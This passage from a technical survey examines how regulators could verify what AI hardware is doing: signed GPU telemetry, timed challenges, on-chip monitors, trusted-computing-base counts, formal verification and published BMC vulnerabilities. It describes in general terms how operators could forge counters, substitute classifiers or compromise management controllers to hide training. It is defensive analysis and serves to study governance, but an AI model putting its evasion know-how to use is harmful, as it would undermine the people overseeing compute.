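2. Signed telemetry. The device must sign its readings with a key rooted in hardware. Each message must also include a fresh random number from the verifier, so that nobody can pass off an old recording as a new one.
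3. Attested monitoring code. The verifier needs proof that the right program is running, with the right classifier inside it, because an operator could substitute a classifier that labels everything as inference.

Attested code addresses integrity, while the protected read path and the signature address genuineness. The read path is probably the hardest of the three to provide, and the other two are of little use without it. A signature shows which device sent a number, but not whether the number was true when it reached the device.

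A BMC or DPU that receives GPU readings from the host's driver does not meet the read-path condition, even though it has its own processor and network port.

How much this matters depends on the adversary. Rahman and Tajdari first consider a cloud tenant who controls only the programs on the machine. The provider controls the operating system and reads the counters itself, so its readings should be genuine and the published detection rates are a reasonable guide. But many tenants also run the operating system and its GPU driver. The detection rates hold against those tenants, and against an owner who hides training from a regulator, only if all three conditions are met. Nobody has yet tested the classifier on a system that meets them.

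### Timed challenges to an untrusted GPU

A verifier could also do without counters. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, assume in their most demanding case that neither the host nor the GPU is trustworthy. They note that a host with enough privileges can reset, forge or suppress the GPU's counters, and that the H100 has no sealed log of its use. Instead of asking the GPU how busy it is, their verifier sends it a problem, checks the answer and measures how long it took. A late answer suggests that the GPU was busy with something else. They tested four kinds of problem:

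- A search puzzle. The GPU tries one input after another until a hash function, which turns any input into a number that is practically unpredictable, gives a result below a set target. This occupies many of the GPU's cores and much of its memory bandwidth.
- A matrix puzzle. The GPU multiplies large matrices on its tensor cores, the units that do most of the arithmetic in AI models.
- A delay puzzle. The GPU squares a very large number over and over. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra cores cannot speed up a single chain.
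- A memory test. The verifier fills a large part of the GPU's memory with random data and later, at a moment the operator cannot predict, asks for a calculation that needs scattered pieces of it. If the data is no longer in the GPU's own memory, fetching it takes longer.

Each attempt at the search puzzle succeeds with probability p, so the GPU needs 1/p attempts on average, but the number varies widely between rounds. The verifier therefore has to average the times from many rounds, and accepts that the GPU is doing the required work if the average stays below a limit. The delay puzzle is much more predictable because it takes a fixed number of steps.

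Monfared and colleagues ran their tests on a T4, a small older GPU, and on an H100. The puzzles took longer when a language model was running on the same GPU, and larger models generally caused longer delays. For the memory test, they put 60 GB of data on the H100. In 550 measurements, moving the data to the host's memory delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds, which is easy to detect. A model with 72 billion parameters did not fit beside the data, so running it pushed some of the data out and made the answers late.

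The overhead is considerable. The three puzzles have to run continuously, which uses electricity and slows the customer's own work. The memory test takes little time, but on an H100 with 80 GB of memory it would leave only 20 GB for everything else. It may therefore suit a GPU that is supposed to be idle, but it is hardly practical on one in use.

The interpretation is also weaker than Rahman and Tajdari's. The competing jobs were language models running inference, so the delays show that a GPU was busy but not that it was training. The paper sets no formal limits on acceptable delay and gives no false-positive or false-negative rates. Monfared and colleagues propose using tiny rounding differences to identify the model of GPU that produced an answer, but these differences cannot identify an individual chip.

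The experiments did not use independent hardware. A Python program on the host issued most of the challenges and timed the answers, although one test of the memory method used a remote connection and still distinguished the two cases. In real use, the verifier would have to run the clock outside the operator's control and allow for network delays.

### Monitors built into the chip

The other way to avoid the host is to check the counters on the GPU itself. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) presents a software monitor and a hardware version of it. Both check whether a GPU program behaves as it did in an earlier run known to be good. The software version records counters such as the number of instructions executed and the amount of data read from memory. It adds a marker before and after each step of the program so that it can compare the steps one by one even if some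 run late. It raises an alarm after four mismatches in a row.

The software version ran on two real GPUs, a V100 and an RTX 4060. For four kinds of attack on GPU programs, its average detection rates were 95% to 100% and its average false-positive rates were 2% to 9%. The worst false-positive rate for a single program was 25%. Some programs finish so quickly that the monitor gets fewer than 20 readings, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

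A processor thread on the host collected the readings, and Almusaddar and colleagues assume that nobody can tamper with the counters or their collection. This assumption is reasonable for their adversary, an ordinary remote user who attacks someone else's GPU program, but it leaves out an owner and an intruder who controls the host.

The hardware version, ShadowScope+, would put the comparison on the GPU and remove the host from the process. It exists only in simulation, on a chip that resembles the GTX 480 and has 15 groups of compute units, compared with 80 on the V100. In the simulation, ShadowScope+ slowed programs by 4.6% on average and added about 0.03% to the chip's area. These figures are some evidence that the hardware would add little overhead, but not that it would withstand an attack on the checking unit itself.

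In *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*, Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026) propose a separate security chip with direct wiring to the AI chip's sensors. It would sit on top of the AI chip or connect to several AI chips through a shared base layer. They designed it for edge devices such as smart cameras and vehicles, and claim that it would be tamper-resistant and would keep working if the operating system were compromised.

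The researchers did not build the chip. Their data come from L40S GPUs in a university cluster, where a program with ordinary user rights read NVML counters ten times a second. They recorded six workloads for five minutes each and found that the workloads' averages could be distinguished using a few measurements, including power, clock speed and PCIe traffic. They report no detection or false-positive rates.

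Some of Benda and colleagues' readings show why a monitor's designer should check the counters first. In the workload that imitated cryptocurrency mining, the counter for the compute units stayed at 0%, although the GPU drew twice its idle power and ran at a high clock speed. The researchers interpret this as mining code escaping the counter. But according to their table, this workload used the same matrix multiplication as the training workload, which registered 99.7%, so a fault in the counter or the set-up is also possible.

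Another workload repeatedly copied 1 GB blocks from the GPU to the host, yet the counter for outgoing traffic averaged 603 KB/s. At that rate, copying a single block would take about 28 minutes, but the whole recording lasted five minutes. The counter was evidently not measuring all the traffic, even though nobody had tried to falsify it.

A correct counter can also mislead when it measures someone else's work. In earlier runs on shared GPUs, Benda and colleagues found that a supposedly idle GPU was 99% busy because other people's jobs were running on it.

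The table compares where each project got its evidence. None of them tested a working monitor on hardware outside the host's control.

| Project | Assumption about readings | Source of the test data | Independent hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Genuine, if three hardware conditions hold | NVML counters read by the host; nine GPU models | None, apart from a smart plug used to check power on one desktop |
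| Monfared and colleagues | Counters not trusted; timing used instead | Challenges to a T4 and an H100, mostly issued and timed by the host | None |
| ShadowScope | Counters and their collection trusted | Counters read by the host; V100 and RTX 4060 | None |
| ShadowScope+ | Counters trusted | Simulated GPU | Simulated only |
| Benda and colleagues | Direct wiring to sensors would make them trustworthy | NVML counters read by the host; L40S | Proposed but not built |

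### Reading another computer's memory

Counters show how hard a GPU is working but not what it is working on. A monitor that reads memory, such as DOCA Argus, can provide more information, such as which programs are running on the host, but it receives only raw bytes and must interpret them. Security researchers call the difference between the bytes and their meaning the semantic gap.

Garfinkel and Rosenblum (2003), in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection*, faced this problem when they moved an intrusion detector from inside the computer it watched to beside the hypervisor. A detector inside the operating system can observe much of the computer's activity but is easy to attack, while one on the network is harder to attack but can observe little. Their detector was meant to observe as much as the first while being better protected. To interpret the computer's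 memory, it needed a software library that described how the watched operating system organized its data.

Copilot, which Petroni and colleagues described in 2004, ran on a separate processor on a PCI card instead of relying on a hypervisor. It read the host's memory directly and reported over its own connection. It hashed the kernel's code and some important tables and compared the hashes with known good values. This avoids much of the semantic gap, because the monitor only has to check that certain bytes have not changed.

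The method does not work for data that changes constantly, such as the list of running programs, because such data has no single correct hash. A monitor has to interpret this data to check it, which makes the monitor depend on the host. Like Argus, it needs a map of the host's kernel. It can read memory but not the processor's internal registers, so it must rely partly on assumptions about where the kernel keeps its records. It also reads memory while the host is running, so some parts of its copy may be slightly older than others.

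The monitor reads records that the kernel maintains. An intruder who controls the kernel can falsify them. The monitor will then copy the false records exactly, and the conclusion drawn from them will be wrong even though the monitor's code is intact.

GPU memory may be harder still to interpret. A model's weights are long arrays of numbers, and their arrangement depends on the software that put them there. In principle, a monitor could take two samples some time apart and look for changes, since training alters the weights and inference normally doesn't. But it would first have to know which numbers are weights, because inference constantly writes large amounts of temporary data to the same memory.

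### Encryption that shuts out the monitor

Confidential computing can stop a monitor from reading memory at all, because the hardware cannot distinguish an inspector from an attacker. NVIDIA's version, for example, blocks third-party devices from reading GPU memory. On the host, a DPU that tried to list the programs in an encrypted virtual machine would either get encrypted data or have its reads blocked.

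A verifier cannot treat encryption as a sign of cheating, because a company may have good reasons to hide its model from a cloud provider. Yet confidential computing may not stop the most capable thieves. Monfared and colleagues cite researchers who have broken such systems cheaply, and note that NVIDIA does not claim its version can withstand advanced physical attacks. A determined attacker may therefore gain access more easily than an honest monitor without a key.

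One solution is to put the monitor inside the protected environment, where it can read the unencrypted data. The customer then has to trust the monitor's code as well, because a flaw in it could expose the weights. This makes the monitor part of the TCB for the claim that the customer's data is secret.

Petrie and Aarne want to limit what such a monitor discloses. In their design, a guarantee processor automatically checks whether the rules are followed, without having to share the model's details with auditors. They compare this to a zero-knowledge proof, which is a way to prove a claim mathematically without revealing anything else. The comparison is a little generous, because anyone can check a mathematical proof, while the verifier here has to trust the processor that did the checking.

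The monitor could instead stay outside and use only power, temperature and similar readings, which memory encryption does not hide. Rahman and Tajdari's method is appealing for this reason, but such readings can also leak secrets. According to Almusaddar and colleagues, administrators often disable access to a GPU's detailed performance counters because attackers can use them to spy on other people's work. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments that recovered the structure and weights of AI models from physical signals such as electromagnetic emissions.

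The nine NVML counters are much coarser than the signals in those experiments, and reading them once a second presumably reveals little about a model. More detailed readings would give the verifier better evidence but would also reveal more to an attacker. Rahman and Tajdari suggest testing whether faster sampling improves detection, and any such test should also measure how much more the readings reveal about the model.

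## How a trusted computing base is counted and what its size predicts

Moving a monitor off the host removes some code from its TCB and adds other code. Whether the total shrinks depends on what the verifier counts. Under the definition of a TCB, the verifier should state the claim exactly, then count every part whose failure could lead the verifier to accept the claim when it is false.

What a system claims to guarantee can greatly change what its TCB must include. *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (Drean, Jepsen and colleagues, 2024) describes Argos, which gives customers evidence that a server has run the right calculation on their encrypted data. The server never decrypts the data, so Argos has to keep the calculation intact but has no customer secrets to protect. The only secret is a signing key, which sits on a separate chip. Drean and colleagues could therefore remove the defenses against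 programs that spy on each other through shared hardware, a kind of attack that has defeated many similar systems. The TCB consists of a security monitor of fewer than 18,000 lines of code and an application of about 50,000, and the paper assumes that neither has bugs. It also excludes denial of service, which a verifier of AI training would have to address.

The rule also covers things that have no lines of code, such as a power sensor, a manufacturer's signing key or an administrator who knows the password. A line count therefore gives only a minimum size for the TCB.

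### One claim, three monitors

Suppose a verifier wants to check the claim "these GPUs did no training last night". Any monitor needs a reliable clock, a way to identify the GPUs and a way to tell training from other work. The rest of the TCB depends on where the monitor runs.

An agent on the host could read the GPUs' counters through NVIDIA's driver, classify the readings and send a report. Its TCB includes the agent, the host's kernel with the driver inside it, any hypervisor, the boot firmware and the GPU firmware that supplies the counters. It also includes the BMC, because the BMC can replace the host's firmware. The DPU may also belong in it. *safeL4* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2027), a paper about a small operating system kernel, counts every device with unrestricted direct memory access as trusted, because such a device can bypass the protections that software sets up. A DPU has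 this access if the host's IOMMU is off.

A monitor on the DPU that works like Argus does not need the agent, but it still depends on the host kernel's records being accurate. The hypervisor and boot firmware stay in the TCB because they can alter the kernel. The DPU adds its own processors, firmware, copy of Ubuntu Linux and management system, so moving the monitor to the DPU makes the TCB larger for this claim.

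Moving monitoring from the host to a DPU may still be worthwhile, because it can improve protection even when it enlarges the TCB. An intruder who takes over the host can stop an agent there, but cannot stop a properly isolated DPU or erase what it has already logged.

The DPU is better at supporting claims about its own traffic, such as "less than 10 GB left this server through this card last night". If zero trust is on, the host's kernel cannot change the card's count, so the kernel is no longer part of the TCB. But such a claim is little evidence about training, because the training traffic in a DGX B300 goes through other cards.

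If power sensors report directly to the BMC, the TCB can exclude the host's kernel and driver. The verifier must instead trust the BMC's processor and firmware, the sensors, the wiring and whoever has the password. BMC firmware often contains Linux too; OpenBMC, a widely used open-source version, is a Linux distribution. If the BMC relies on the GPUs' own power readings instead of measuring the supply itself, the TCB also includes the GPUs' firmware. If the BMC accepts new firmware or settings from the host, the TCB includes the host's kernel again. The size of this TCB therefore depends heavily on the fourth condition for an out-of-band monitor, that the host has no administrative control over it.

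The BMC's log supports the claim only if the power stayed near its idle level all night. Otherwise, the verifier would need a classifier that can recognize training from power readings alone.

| Part | Agent on the host | Argus-style monitor on a DPU | BMC reading power sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's kernel and GPU driver | In | In | Out, unless the host can reconfigure the BMC |
| Hypervisor and boot firmware | In | In | Out, on the same condition |
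| GPU firmware | In | Out, unless the monitor also uses GPU metrics | Out, if the sensors measure the supply |
| DPU, with its own Linux | In, if it has unrestricted access to host memory | In | Out |
| BMC, often with its own Linux | In | In | In |
| Method of recognizing training | Classifier for GPU counters | Judgment about which programs train models | Idle power, or a classifier for power |

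The BMC is in the TCB in all three cases, so even a verifier who never reads its log has to consider whether attackers can take it over.

### How large the parts are

Lim, Eyers and colleagues (2024, *Securing Monolithic Kernels using Compartmentalization*) used the tool SLOCCount to count about 24 million lines in version 6.4 of the Linux kernel. De Matos and Ahvenjärvi (2022) gave 22.7 million, of which about 72% were device drivers. Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018, *The Jury Is In*) gave 26 million. The kernel has grown since 2018, so their higher figure presumably reflects a different way of treating comments, blank lines and supporting files.

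None of these totals is the amount of code that a working computer runs, because each machine loads only the drivers for its own hardware. A fair comparison of the host and the DPU would count the code that each one uses. Counting 24 million lines for the host and none for the DPU would be wrong, as would counting 24 million for each. The DPU's count would probably be smaller, since its manufacturer knows exactly what hardware it has to support.

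Linux is a monolithic kernel, so its drivers, file systems and network software all run with full privileges. A microkernel gives full privileges only to basic functions, such as managing memory and passing messages, and runs the rest as ordinary programs. The best-known example is seL4, which Lim and colleagues put at about 9,000 lines of code. Its family of kernels has stayed small. Biggs and colleagues report that the original L4 had 6,000 lines and that seL4 had 9,000 some twenty years later.

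Even for seL4, the line count depends on the processor and the counting method. De Matos and Ahvenjärvi give a range of 9,000 to 18,000 lines across processors. Martins and Pinto (2023), in *Shedding Light on Static Partitioning Hypervisors for Arm-based Mixed-Criticality Systems*, counted 14,758 lines for an Arm chip, using the single merged file that seL4's build system produces.

To run a virtual machine, seL4 also needs a virtual machine monitor, which manages the machine and imitates devices for it. The version that Martins and Pinto tested had 40,223 lines, almost three times as many as the kernel. But each virtual machine has a separate copy, and a flaw in one copy does not expose the others. Martins and Pinto therefore count a TCB for each virtual machine, made up of the shared kernel and that machine's monitor.

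Martins and Pinto also measured three other hypervisors, including Bao, which had 8,423 lines, and Jailhouse, which had 9,929 plus 2,180 in a Linux module. Jailhouse relies on Linux to start the computer, and this copy of Linux then continues to help manage the virtual machines. They consider it arguably part of every virtual machine's TCB, which would make Jailhouse's own code, about 12,000 lines, a tiny part of the total.

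The third, Xen, had about 67,000 lines with almost every optional feature turned off. Xen's own counting tool ignores header files, which made up about an eighth of that total. Many of Xen's richer features also require a privileged virtual machine, which typically runs Linux. A line count for Xen means little without the configuration and the counting method.

The safeL4 kernel, which will appear at a conference in April 2027, shows how much trusted code can lie outside the part that developers advertise. Xu and colleagues wrote it in Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error. They use Rust instead of the processor's memory protection to separate programs from one another. This makes the kernel faster but adds the compiler and Rust's standard libraries to the TCB.

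The safeL4 microkernel has 11,688 lines of source code, including 1,765 that use Rust's "unsafe" mode, in which the programmer has to guarantee what the compiler cannot check. Xu and colleagues separately counted the trusted lines that end up in the finished system. Rust's libraries contributed 6,248 of these, or about 70%, and the kernel and everything else contributed 2,720. Asterinas, a larger kernel also written in Rust, had 9,442 trusted lines from the libraries and 11,090 from other code. Xu and colleagues caution that such counts do not fully represent the TCB, because they leave out the compiler, the boot firmware and the hardware.

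The imbalance is greater in MicroHasTEE, a framework for writing firmware for small chips in Haskell. Krook (2026) counts 36,587 lines in its TCB. About 400 of them are the framework itself, and all the code written for the project, including drivers and start-up code, comes to 4,548. The other 88% is the Haskell compiler, runtime system and base library, although Krook thinks the figure for the base library is probably too high.

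Krook leaves another compiler, the linker, the assembler and the standard C library out of the line count, while acknowledging that they are also trusted. In the example program, a door lock controller, the C library and its support code took up 72 KiB of each firmware image of about 230 KiB, so the count excluded nearly a third of the code on the chip.

Most of NVIDIA's GPU firmware is closed, so an outsider can measure the size of the files but cannot count the lines of source code. Anyone can count the lines in OpenBMC, but the count depends on which components a manufacturer selects, and it omits any code the manufacturer adds.

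| Software | Lines | Who counted | What to keep in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux 6.4 | About 24 million | Lim and colleagues, 2024 | Whole source; each machine uses only part |
| Xen on Arm | About 67,000 | Martins and Pinto, 2023 | Almost all optional features off; headers included |
| MicroHasTEE | 36,587 | Krook, 2026 | Includes one compiler but not the C library or the other tools |
| seL4 on Arm | 14,758 | Martins and Pinto, 2023 | Add 40,223 for a virtual machine monitor |
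| Jailhouse on Arm | 12,109 | Martins and Pinto, 2023 | Leaves out the Linux it depends on |
| safeL4 | 8,968 | Xu and colleagues, 2027 | Trusted lines in the finished system; no compiler |
| seL4 | About 9,000 | Lim and colleagues, 2024 | Kernel only |
| Bao on Arm | 8,423 | Martins and Pinto, 2023 | Depends on standard firmware to start |

### From size to safety

Biggs and colleagues give the usual argument for a small TCB, which is that almost all code has bugs and more code has more bugs, so a TCB gains vulnerabilities as it grows. The argument is sound if everything else stays the same, but very little does when a monitor moves from a host to a different device.

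The number of bugs per line varies considerably. Biggs and colleagues cite one estimate of 6 faults per 1,000 lines on average and 0.5 to 1 at best, and another of 1 to 3. They calculate that Linux would have about 13,000 bugs even at 0.5 per 1,000 lines. The highest of these rates is twelve times the lowest, so carelessly written code could contain as many faults as carefully written code twelve times its size.

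A factor of twelve would not change the comparison between Linux and seL4, because even if a server used only a tenth of Linux, that tenth would be more than 250 times the size of seL4. The same factor could easily change a comparison between the Linux on a host and the Linux on a DPU or BMC, where the sizes are much closer and the manufacturer has added code that fewer people have examined.

Most bugs are also useless to an attacker. Lim and colleagues report that people found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in Linux over five years, far fewer than the number of bugs it probably contains. To exploit a vulnerability, an attacker has to get the vulnerable code to run and usually has to supply its input. Lim and colleagues mention a flaw in a Wi-Fi driver that could have let an attacker run code inside the kernel. The flaw is serious on a laptop, but a server without Wi-Fi never loads the driver.

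Management devices are exposed to attack because much of their code exists to accept requests over a network. A DPU that reads the host's memory is also exposed through that memory, because an intruder on the host may have written the records the DPU decodes. The decoding software therefore has to handle hostile data even if the intruder cannot log in to the DPU.

The risk from a flaw also depends on how long it stays unfixed. Developers make more than 75,000 changes to Linux every year, according to Lim and colleagues, and operators are used to installing updates. But a firmware fix usually has to pass from the chip maker to the server maker and then to the operator, who may have to take the machine out of service to install it.

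An example with invented numbers shows how these factors can outweigh size. It compares the software on a host with the software on a management device, for an attacker who has some access to both.

| Invented example | Host | Management device |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code in use | 5,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Exploitable flaws per 1,000 lines | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Exploitable flaws | 100 | 50 |
| Share the attacker can reach | 2% | 10% |
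| Reachable flaws | 2 | 5 |
| Average days until repair | 30 | 180 |
| Reachable flaws × days | 60 | 900 |

The device has a fifth as much code as the host and half as many flaws, but an attacker can reach two and a half times as many flaws on the device. Accounting for repair time, the device is fifteen times as exposed as the host. If the device's code had the same flaw rate as the host's, 0.02 per 1,000 lines, the attacker could reach two flaws on each, so the device's smaller size would not reduce the number of reachable flaws.

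Isolating the device may be an easier remedy than rewriting its software. If the operator put the device on a closed network and cut the reachable share from 10% to 1%, the expected number of reachable flaws would fall from 5 to 0.5, the same reduction as deleting nine-tenths of the code.

The result can differ when the adversary is the owner, who can reach the management network and log in to the device. The reachable share might then be 60% on both machines, which would give the host 60 reachable flaws and the device 30, so the smaller TCB would be safer. This helps a verifier only a little, because the owner already administers the host and needs no flaw to defeat an agent running there, while one flaw may be enough to defeat the monitor on the device.

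### How much damage a flaw does

The severity of a flaw depends on how developers have divided the code, a difference left out of the example, where all flaws count as equally serious. A flaw in any driver of a monolithic kernel can give an attacker control of the whole system, whereas a microkernel system runs the same driver as a separate program with access to its own device and little else.

Biggs and colleagues tried to measure how much this helps. They took all 115 Linux vulnerabilities listed as critical in late 2017 (at least 9 out of 10 on a standard severity scale). They then imagined an operating system built on seL4 with all the functions of Linux, and asked what each vulnerability would do to an application running on it. They assumed the application had no bugs of its own and needed a network connection, stored files and a display.

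Two of the authors independently put each vulnerability into one of five categories, and the third decided where they disagreed. The categories were:

- The microkernel design eliminates the threat to the application.
- The design eliminates the threat only if someone has also proved the microkernel correct.
- The design reduces the damage, because the flaw affects a service that the application uses but not the whole system.
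- The design makes no difference, as with flaws in hardware or the boot loader.
- There is too little information to judge.

One vulnerability in the first category, in a driver for wireless peripherals, could crash the Linux kernel and possibly let an attacker take control of it. On the imaginary system, the attacker would have gained only the driver's few privileges. Another flaw, a memory management mistake that affected some Nexus devices, let an application gain the kernel's privileges. A microkernel also has to manage memory, so only a proof that its code is correct would rule out this kind of mistake.

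Biggs and colleagues concluded that 96% of the vulnerabilities would no longer be critical. The microkernel design alone would eliminate 29%, or about 33 of them, and a verified microkernel would eliminate 40%, or about 46. According to the paper's conclusion, quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Study Argues Monolithic OS Design Leads To Critical Exploits*, 57% would be eliminated or reduced to low severity. That leaves 39% that would fall between low and critical severity and could still be serious.

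The study has several limits, some of which it discusses. Flaws that attackers can exploit over a network are more likely to be rated critical, so the sample may not represent other serious flaws. The study's hypothetical application also takes every possible precaution, such as encrypting what it sends in case the network software is compromised. Few real applications take such precautions, because they would gain little from them on Linux.

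Three further problems seem more important. First, the operating system did not exist, so the authors had to judge how well its developers would have separated the parts. Second, the authors wanted to show the value of a design their own group had developed, and nobody outside the group checked the ratings. Third, the study includes only flaws that Linux had. A new operating system with the same functions would have new flaws, possibly including some in the communication between its parts.

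The percentages are therefore best treated as an optimistic estimate. They also reflect how the code is divided more than how much of it there is. The imaginary system might contain as much code as Linux, but less of it runs with full privileges, and each application depends on less of it.

A BMC or DPU that runs ordinary Linux gets little of this benefit internally. If its signing key and its network software share a kernel, a kernel flaw reachable over the network can expose the key. With a microkernel, a compromised network program could block the monitor's reports but not forge them.

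### What a formal proof covers

Size is more strongly connected to safety when the code is small enough to prove correct. A formal proof shows that a program behaves properly in every case within the proof's assumptions, while testing can show this only for the cases tested. A computer checks each step of the proof.

For seL4, researchers wrote a precise description of what the kernel should do in response to every request, then proved that the C code never does anything the description forbids. They also proved that the description enforces security properties, including that a program cannot read or change data without permission. Finally, they proved that the binary that runs on the processor matches the C code. These proofs rule out whole classes of error, such as a request that makes the kernel overwrite the wrong memory.

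Verification takes a lot of work. Lim and colleagues put the effort for seL4's roughly 9,000 lines at 11 person-years. Cog Systems' *Microkernels Really Do Improve Security* (2018), a reprint of a blog post by Heiser, gives the rule of thumb that effort grows with the square of the code's size. Linux is about 2,700 times the size of seL4, so by this rule verifying it would take about 78 million person-years. The rule is surely too crude to extrapolate this far, but it helps explain why Heiser considers verifying Linux "completely out of the question".

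This gives a practical meaning to Anderson's demand for a mechanism small enough to analyze completely. Cutting a system from 100,000 lines to 10,000 may make it possible to prove the code correct, while cutting one from 24 million lines to 2 million probably removes many bugs but still leaves code that nobody can prove correct.

A proof still depends on assumptions, and these belong to the TCB. The processor and memory must behave as specified, and the boot firmware must start the kernel in the right state. A device that can write directly to memory without restriction can break the proven protections. The tools that check the proof may also belong to the TCB. For Atmosphere, a verified kernel written in Rust, Xu and colleagues list the verification software and the compiler among the trusted parts.

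A proof of correctness also has to cover the version that runs. Martins and Pinto reported in 2023 that seL4's proofs covered only certain configurations and excluded those that use several processor cores. A BlueField-3 DPU has 16 cores, so the proofs would not have covered one copy of seL4 running across all of them at that time. Researchers were also still working to prove that programs cannot leak information through the timing of their actions.

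The specification may also leave out properties that monitoring needs. For example, a proof that programs on a BMC cannot interfere with one another does not show that the power sensor is accurate or that the classifier recognizes training.

Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine is a formally verified component, written in Rust, that keeps virtual machines apart on servers with Amazon's Graviton5 processors. It controls the tables that determine which physical memory each virtual machine can use, according to AWS's 2025 announcement, *Nitro Isolation Engine*. AWS made the engine generally available in June 2026, and InfoQ (2026) reports that the Graviton5 servers are the first in a major public cloud with formally verified isolation between virtual machines.

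AWS (2026) claims to have proved four things about the engine:

- It makes no memory errors.
- It does not crash while running.
- It behaves as its specification says.
- It allows no unauthorized flow of information between virtual machines.

The models and proofs came to about 260,000 lines when AWS announced the engine and had grown to 330,000 by 2026. A computer checks them, but people have to read the parts that define what "correct" and "unauthorized" mean.

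AWS calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor, but it has verified only the engine, which is one component of the hypervisor. According to The Mainstream's *AWS launches Graviton5 with 192 cores and formally verified VM isolation technology*, the existing hypervisor still creates, schedules and moves virtual machines, while the engine checks any action that affects them. This division is sensible because a flaw in the larger part should not let one customer read another's data.

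But the four claims do not include availability. If a verifier's monitor ran in one of these virtual machines, the engine could protect the monitor's memory while the unverified part of the hypervisor gave the monitor no processor time. The verifier also could not use the proof to learn what the GPUs in another server had been doing.

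## How secure server management controllers have proved

A small TCB does little good if attackers can easily take over the device that holds it. The fourth premise of the argument for moving a monitor to a lower layer was that that layer resists attack in practice. The best evidence comes from BMCs, which security researchers have been breaking into since at least 2013.

### What an intruder gains

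An intruder who controls the BMC can read the host's data and run programs on it, as an intruder who controls the host can, but can also cut the server's power, use its keyboard and screen remotely, replace its firmware and choose what it boots. In *Lights Out*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Moore (2026) points out that a BMC starts before the host and keeps running while the host is off. HD Moore founded runZero, which sells software for finding devices on networks and judging their risks.

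Reinstalling the operating system, the usual remedy for a compromised server, leaves the BMC unchanged because the BMC keeps its firmware, settings and accounts in a separate memory chip. Updating the BMC's firmware may not remove malware from it either. iLOBleed, a rootkit (malicious software that hides deep in a system) found in HPE's iLO 4 controllers in 2021, could wipe the host's disks on command and survived firmware updates by faking their installation. The firmware version a BMC reports therefore gives a verifier little evidence of what it is running.

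Security tools on the host do not help much, because they examine the software above the BMC. The researcher Dan Farmer, whose work drew attention to these problems in 2013, called the server "blind and impotent" against its BMC.

Some BMCs can also read the host's memory. In 2019, researchers used this ability on an iLO 4 to recover encryption keys from a host that the NotPetya malware had locked. An intruder could use the same access to steal secrets. According to Moore, the host's IOMMU can block such access by some other controllers. The IOMMU setting that DOCA Argus requires may remove this defense.

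### Commands from the host

On many servers, an administrator on the host can manage the BMC through a channel on the server board without a separate password. In OpenBMC, commands sent over this channel have full administrator rights, so anyone with administrator rights on the host can add a BMC account, change a password or install new firmware. OpenBMC has a filter that limits the channel to approved commands, but it is off by default. Lenovo lets the operator choose what level of access the channel gives.

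The host may also have access to the BMC that its designers did not intend. Moore describes Pantsdown, a flaw public since January 2019 that let software on the host read and change all the memory of BMCs built on certain ASPEED chips. Firmware can close this path, but affected parts continued to ship for years. Eclypsium, a firmware security company, later found flaws in AMI's MegaRAC firmware that let an attacker gain the highest privileges on the BMC, over the network or from a compromised host. According to TechSpot, MegaRAC is in millions of devices.

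A BMC with an open channel of this kind fails the fourth condition for an out-of-band monitor, and an intruder on the host can take over the BMC without exploiting a flaw.

### runZero's research

Moore's team collected 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors and spent July 2026 analyzing them, relying heavily on language models. They confirmed 123 vulnerabilities and drafted 35 advisories covering eight vendors. runZero lists OpenBMC, AMI MegaRAC and products from Supermicro, HPE, Dell, Raritan, H3C and Fujitsu as affected. The Raritan products are power devices, so not all the vulnerabilities are in BMCs. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's security team had earlier found 18 vulnerabilities in data-center BMC firmware and built working exploits for nine.

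Much of runZero's work concerned the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI), which is older than Redfish, the other standard way to reach a BMC over a network. Moore counts only one published flaw in the core IPMI protocol between 2013 and this research. That low count is probably due more to a lack of scrutiny than to the quality of the code.

The severity of the flaws is harder to judge because runZero is withholding most details while vendors prepare fixes. Combined, the most serious flaws let an attacker without a password run code on the host. Network World quotes Moore telling the DEF CON conference in August that this was now possible for "the majority of IPMI devices in the world", but his slides describe the work as "mostly complete (if spotty)" and mark some results as conditional. The live tests covered nine physical servers, of five models from two vendors, and much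 of the other testing used emulated devices. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers can be easily backdoored* reports that many of the flaws require the attacker to log in first.

Moore's DEF CON version of *Lights Out* estimates that the new flaws raised the share of devices an attacker could trivially exploit from 12% to 30% on companies' internal networks and from 8% to 21% on the public internet. These figures include devices with default or weak passwords and those with flaws that let an attacker run code or gain administrator rights. They exclude many devices whose only weakness is disclosing data derived from a password.

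The gap between runZero's figures for internal networks (30%) and the internet (21%) may come mostly from how it counted, though Network World concludes that internal networks are less secure. Of the 126,151 internet hosts that answered the scan, 27,796 (22%) were decoys set up to attract attackers. The scanner did not test them, but Moore left them in the total. If the 21% is a share of that total, as his other figures suggest, removing the decoys raises it to about 27%, close to the internal figure.

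*Lights Out* (todb, 2026), published on runZero's blog on September 15, describes critical flaws in OpenBMC that let an attacker bypass the login and gain extra privileges. Network World had already reported one that let an attacker log in as any user. Such a flaw can affect many systems because Supermicro's newest servers, NVIDIA's BlueField, Intel, Google and other large cloud companies all use OpenBMC.

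An administrator can set up zero trust on a BlueField DPU from the DPU's own BMC, so an intruder who gained administrator rights there might be able to undo it.

### Lava's scan and the conflicting totals

In July 2026 the Israeli security company Lava published the results of a search for BMCs that anyone on the internet could reach. It found 36,872 that answered IPMI requests, of which 24,650 disclosed data derived from a password to users who had not logged in. An attacker can use this data to test password guesses on their own computer, where the BMC cannot count the failures or lock the account. No patch exists, because the IPMI 2.0 standard requires the disclosure. The standard dates from 2004 (SC Media, *IPMI bug in BMCs found after 22 years, exposes 24,000-plus servers*).

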